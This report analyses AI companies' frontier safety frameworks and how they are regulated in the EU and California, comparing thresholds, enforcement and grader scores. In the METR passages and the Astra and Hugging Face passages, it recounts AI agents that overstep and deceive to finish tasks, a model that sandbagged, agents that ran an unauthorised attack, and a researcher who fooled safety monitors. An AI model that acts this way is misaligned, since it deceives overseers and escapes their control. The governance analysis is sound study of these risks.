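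This separation matters in a case like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because if OpenAI breaks only the Preparedness Framework, it can argue that it has not broken the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. The ban on misleading statements still limits this defence, because OpenAI can't tell the public that it manages catastrophic risks under a policy it knowingly ignores.

The Frontier Governance Framework uses three tiers for each of three dangers. For cyber attacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the upper two closely match the High and Critical levels. In several places, though, its wording is weaker than the Code's:

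| Subject | The Code | OpenAI's published framework |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests | The company runs them at trigger points throughout a model's life | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
| Outside evaluators | The company must use them, with two exceptions | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
| Skipping a six-monthly report because nothing has changed | Allowed if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools are the same | Allowed if the model's abilities have not "materially changed" |
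| Harmful manipulation | Measurable tiers | No tiers; OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |

The third difference could be important because a model can become more inclined to exceed its instructions without becoming more capable. This kind of behaviour led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Under OpenAI's wording, an increase in that inclination alone wouldn't prevent the company from skipping the regular report. A separate rule might cover such cases, since it calls for an update if something has materially undermined the argument for the model's safety.

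OpenAI could still be complying with the Code despite these differences, because the AI Office receives a fuller version than the published one and OpenAI may do more than it promises. For example, it does use outside evaluators. In California, however, OpenAI has to follow the published document, and a statement that it "may" do something is hard to violate.

The legal duties have also filled gaps in OpenAI's own policy. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to "appropriate safety margins" and describes tiers for loss of control, although OpenAI calls most of those tiers exploratory too. A model at the second tier can reliably evade detection, including by a monitor that reads its reasoning. OpenAI had difficulty detecting sandbagging by GPT-6 Astra, which is relevant to whether that model has reached the second tier, though one experiment doesn't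 settle the question.

OpenAI says Astra has reached the Critical level, which has nearly the same wording as OpenAI's highest tier for cyber attacks. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI needs a fourth tier. Without one, neither OpenAI nor the AI Office would have a defined point at which an even stronger successor would need more protection.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

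SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, so a company can lower its legal risk by promising little. A three-day delay like Anthropic's in 2024 could now count as a violation, while a company that set no deadline would be harder to fine. Anthropic also published a review of its own compliance, and the law may make companies less willing to do the same.

Several companies loosened their rules in the law's first six months. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Google DeepMind removed the tenfold cost reduction from its cyber threshold, and xAI deleted its numerical pass marks. The timing fits the argument but is weak evidence that the law caused the changes. Anthropic gave several other reasons, and Meta added detail in the same period, including example scores that outsiders can cite against it.

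Supporters of SB 53 can answer that it is meant to inform the public. California's legislature found developers' voluntary reporting inconsistent and insufficient, and wanted standardised reports to give people accurate, timely information. If every large developer has to publish its framework and summaries of its test results, customers, journalists and legislators can see which developers promise the least. A company that weakens a rule in its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Employees who assess catastrophic risks can report violations, and the company may not retaliate against them.

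The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports this answer in part. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its framework because both the framework and the model's safety report were public. OpenAI had to explain its interpretation, and outsiders could judge how convincing it was. But Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the law sets a low minimum, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

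Transparency works best against a company that quietly breaks a clear promise. It is less effective when the promise is vague, and a company can publish a weak justification for what it does. For example, Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before it launched Claude Opus 4, and SB 53 would have allowed that. The Code guards better against vagueness because it requires measurable tiers and a minimum standard of testing, so a framework can be inadequate even if the company follows it fully.

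### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and it can fine a company that doesn't respond or gives misleading answers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself. According to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, it can do so when a company's information isn't enough to judge whether the company complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The office can hire experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. Officials therefore don't have to accept a score from a doubtful test in a company's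 report.

EU fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the state would need to prove hundreds of violations to impose a comparable penalty.

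The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One group of requests concerned security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and so included the part of the Code that goes furthest beyond the companies' own frameworks. Another group went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data.

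In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over the breaches during their tests. Both companies have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Accounts of the AI Office's work up to early December describe requests for information, but no fines or evaluations by the Office itself.

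The inquiry may depend on whether the AI Act covers a model that a company is still testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

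The Commission's position is sensible policy, since an attack does the same harm whether or not the model was on sale, but its legal basis is less secure. Article 55 requires companies to deal with risks from a model's development, but a court could decide that the article covers only models that meet the definition. In that case the EU could regulate the tests a company runs before releasing a model, but have little power over a dangerous test of a model that the company never releases.

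According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. It will need the companies' cooperation and considerable expertise, because its sandboxes can fail just as a developer's can.

Virkkunen has suggested that companies' warnings about their own models may be partly marketing. She added that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. But OpenAI and Anthropic released models with extra safeguards after admitting that they couldn't rule out dangerous abilities. If regulators treat such an admission as a reason to block a release, companies will have more reason to write thresholds that their models don't reach.

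## How the cases compare

The leading frameworks all let a company write thresholds that its models won't reach, but outsiders would notice this more easily under some than under others. The table gives the current rules of four developers. OpenAI's column combines its 2025 framework, which the company is rewriting, with the review stages it described in November 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
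|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing trigger | A risk report every 3 to 6 months; a much more capable release; a much riskier internal model | A deployment that might reach a threshold; each move to a new stage | The first public release of a frontier model; later versions if they are much better | A model likely to set a new level of dangerous ability, or one trained with 10^26 operations |
| What the company measures | Ability, alignment and safeguards together | Dangerous abilities, then safeguards; alignment at each stage | Closeness to critical levels | Contribution to threat scenarios |
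| Threshold | Four, described in words | High and Critical, with indicative scores | Critical levels, with alert levels below them | A "substantial" contribution, with some example scores |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | An unnamed "governance function" | Meta, on its own risk rating |
| What follows | A published argument that the benefits justify the risk | Safeguards before release, and for Critical models during development too | A response plan at an alert; a safety case before release at a critical level for misuse | No release until the risk is "moderate or lower" |
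| Outside check | Review of some risk reports; a yearly check of procedure | Outside tests when OpenAI thinks they are warranted; four assessors under contract | Outside testers | Bug bounties, but no audit of the framework |

The most important difference is what a company does when its tests are inconclusive, which now happens often. Meta's cyber rule is the most definite, since a model that passes the first exercises counts as high-risk until harder tests show otherwise. OpenAI followed a similar principle when it took precautions with GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't require the company to do anything after an inconclusive result, and Anthropic dropped its rule for such cases in February 2026.

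The companies also differ in who could stop a release that management wants. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Its reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Anthropic relies partly on its staff. It promises to show each unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously and without going through the officer in charge of the policy. It also pays for a yearly outside review, but only of whether it followed its procedures. Such a review would have caught the three-day delay of 2024 but would not have assessed whether the uplift trial for Claude Opus 4 was large enough.

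### Twelve policies on paper and four companies in practice

In December 2025, METR checked twelve policies for nine elements and quoted the passages it found.

| Element | Policies that have it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at deployment; accountability; rules for updates | 12 each | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | NAVER |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, NAVER, NVIDIA |
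| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, NAVER, xAI |
| Full elicitation | 7 | Cohere, Magic, NAVER, NVIDIA, xAI |

Only six policies had all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Some gaps undermine elements that a policy does have. Magic and xAI had thresholds but no commitment to draw out a model's full ability, so a model could score below a threshold because the test was weak. NVIDIA promised to pause development "when necessary" but had no threshold for deciding when that was.

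METR's count gives firm and loose rules the same credit. G42, for example, presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on public benchmarks than another organisation's model that is definitely below. This saves a smaller developer a lot of testing, but G42 inherits any mistake the other organisation made. The count is also already out of date. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER and xAI have since revised their frameworks, and several changed the rules on pausing or timing that METR had credited.

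METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one, but they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

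METR based these conclusions on three kinds of evidence:

- **Ability.** METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks (one was to hack METR's own systems) and the companies' accounts of how they use agents. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
- **Motive.** METR collected incidents from system cards, private reports by the companies and its own tests, and rated each for how far the agent overstepped and how much it deceived. Agents facing hard tasks routinely did both to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had taken egregious action to gain lasting power.
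- **Monitoring.** A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

The third finding is reassuring only while models have to write down their reasoning to do anything difficult. METR thought this was true of each company's most capable model, partly because the companies had shared details of how they build their models.

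The attack on Hugging Face came two months later. It fits METR's first conclusion fairly well, since hundreds of agents coordinated without permission, although OpenAI had started those agents. It is weak evidence about the second conclusion, which concerned a company that was actively looking, because OpenAI was not monitoring that model.

METR put little weight on misbehaviour benchmarks or staged demonstrations, even though companies rely heavily on such tests in their own arguments. METR could do this because it had real incidents to study, which an outsider with only a system card usually lacks.

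### How graders score the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria it had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The median score was 18%. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

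The weakest area was the analysis of risk, which includes thresholds and the reasons for them. Even a company that copied the best practices would have scored only 39% there. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without that definition, a threshold is hard to criticise, because outsiders can't tell what level of danger the company meant it to prevent.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' answers to a survey. The table shows SaferAI's scores beside the index's two most relevant grades.

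| Company | SaferAI, framework | Index, framework | Index, risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | D- |

The two rankings of frameworks differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, which SaferAI separates by a single percentage point. A third ranking, from AI Lab Watch, differs much more, with Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. SaferAI attributes the difference to its own focus on written commitments. Meta's text described threat scenarios and monitoring in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relied more on wording that left the company discretion. The other two rankings also count things like safety research and published test results, where Google DeepMind does better. All three could be right, since a company's safety work can go well beyond its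 written commitments.

Neither SaferAI's percentages nor the index's letter grades estimate how safe a company is. SaferAI warns that it checks whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good, so a company could get credit for a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. It disclosed this, but a reader might reasonably discount that result. SaferAI graded Anthropic's policy from before the 2026 rewrite, so the top score is for rules that Anthropic has since dropped.

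Grades based on framework documents also don't show whether companies keep their commitments. SaferAI points out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights, which is probably the most important safeguard when a model becomes dangerous.

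### Whether the published results support the conclusions

No company in the index got more than a C+ for risk assessment. The most basic complaint was about xAI. The reviewers found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision, and without one, even a perfect test would have no definite consequence.

At the better companies, the problem is usually in how they draw conclusions from scores, as METR's review of the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 and Epoch AI's review of biology tests both showed. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that companies lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable and for linking a model's abilities to that level of risk.

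Outside reviews of this reasoning also come late. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, on misalignment and on automated research. METR published them 67 and 83 days after the report. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which METR had evaluated separately before its launch. Reviews this late can improve the next report but can do little about decisions the company has already made.

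### What each decision needs from a test

Companies use the same test results for at least six kinds of decision, and a result may be good enough for one but not for another.

| Use | Result it needs | Cost if the result is too low | Cost if it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing safeguards | Which dangerous tasks the model helps with, and how much | Users get dangerous help until someone notices | Researchers get refusals to harmless questions |
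| Setting security | A cautious upper estimate, early in training | A thief can keep the weights permanently | Higher costs and slower research |
| Limiting access | What the model does for ordinary users and for vetted ones | Attackers get the full ability until the company closes their accounts | Defenders go without a useful tool |
| Supporting a safety case | Clear failure on easier tasks, or proof that safeguards withstand attack | Every claim that depends on the result fails with it | The company looks for other evidence or delays |
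| Allowing a training stage | Recent results on alignment and containment | The model causes harm before anyone has released it | Idle computers and a later launch |
| Informing regulators | A method and samples that officials can check | The government prepares too late | Restrictions without good reason, and less trust in the next warning |

A little arithmetic shows how the costs should affect the decision. Suppose *p* is the probability that a model has a dangerous ability. Let *M* be the cost of leaving out a safeguard when the model does have the ability, and *F* the cost of adding it when the model doesn't. Adding the safeguard is worthwhile if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means:

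*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If too little security would be 19 times as bad as unnecessary security, the company should strengthen security once *p* exceeds 5%. If too little restriction on access would be only three times as bad as unnecessary restriction, because the company can close accounts, it should tighten access once *p* exceeds 25%. A test that leaves a 10% chance of danger would then justify stronger security but not tighter access. The ratios are invented, and a company might well choose higher ones for both, but the example shows why it is crude to trigger every safeguard at a single threshold, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did.

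The cost ratio also shows how precise the evidence has to be. Anthropic's staff survey, for example, couldn't distinguish a 2% chance from a 40% one. If the cost ratio is 19, the company should do nothing at 2% and act at 40%.

Decisions about access also depend on how well a company vets its customers. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical, to selected customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the kernel of the Linux operating system. These results show that the model is very useful to defenders but dangerous if attackers get access to it, so OpenAI should test its vetting as seriously as it tests the model.

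Evidence for regulators has to meet a different standard, because officials may have reason to doubt the company that produced it. A vague internal judgement can be enough for a cautious manager to tighten security immediately, but it gives an official very little to check.

### The dispute over making evaluations the cornerstone

METR and Holden Karnofsky originally argued for evaluations on the grounds that a conditional promise needs a condition people can observe. OpenAI wants to apply this idea to the whole industry. According to RBC-Ukraine, it has called for shared capability thresholds, and each developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing the next one. Careful companies would then not be at a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI suggests that the closest available measure of a model's intelligence is perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts text, combined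 with other tests.

Shared thresholds would make it harder for one company to quietly weaken its rules. But perplexity measures general ability, and OpenAI accepts that intelligence scores don't show whether people can control a model. So the first safeguard OpenAI would require is evidence that developers can monitor their systems well enough.

Critics object that tests can establish only a lower limit on a model's ability. One response is to add safeguards when a result is inconclusive, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but this becomes burdensome when nearly every result is inconclusive. METR's Frontier Risk Report instead combined tests with real incidents, details of the models' design and attacks on the monitors. This allowed METR to state an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed, but it required unusual access, and the conclusion covered only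 a few months.

A second objection is that each company assesses its own work. SaferAI found that seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audits, which are routine in other dangerous industries. Supporters can point to outside evaluators, but these depend on the companies for access. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and the credit to run them. This support creates a much smaller conflict of interest than a fee would, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. Still, a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can decline the next assessment, unless the law requires one.

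The third objection is that companies can rewrite their thresholds. xAI is perhaps the clearest example. Its draft framework set specific thresholds for cyber ability. Grok 4 exceeded them in July 2025, and the final framework, published the next month, left them out. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments had put a durable alternative in place. thezvi argues that Anthropic's rewrite broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

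Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the index's reviewers, says companies now plan to release new systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe. That is too strong a claim about the whole industry, since OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests. But no written rule required OpenAI to do this, which partly supports Russell's complaint that companies have abandoned commitments.

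GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, gives the best defence of rewriting commitments. It thinks a company should be honest about its limits instead of leaving in place a commitment it won't follow. That seems right, because people may rely on a false promise instead of preparing for its failure. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own rules. SaferAI proposes that companies state how much risk they accept and explain every change. A company could then replace an outdated test without hiding a decision to accept more risk.

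METR itself raised a fourth objection in January 2025. It argued that testing before release does not adequately manage AI risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released. Companies can answer this by testing earlier, as OpenAI now does at each stage. After July 2026, they also have to show that the test is safe to run.

A company could avoid some of these problems by giving every frontier model its strictest safeguards, regardless of capability test results. It would no longer have to decide exactly when a model becomes dangerous, and it couldn't save money by setting a threshold too high. But it would pay for protection that weaker models don't need, and its customers would get more refusals. It would still need evaluations, because only tests can show whether the safeguards stop a capable attacker and whether a new model needs stronger ones.
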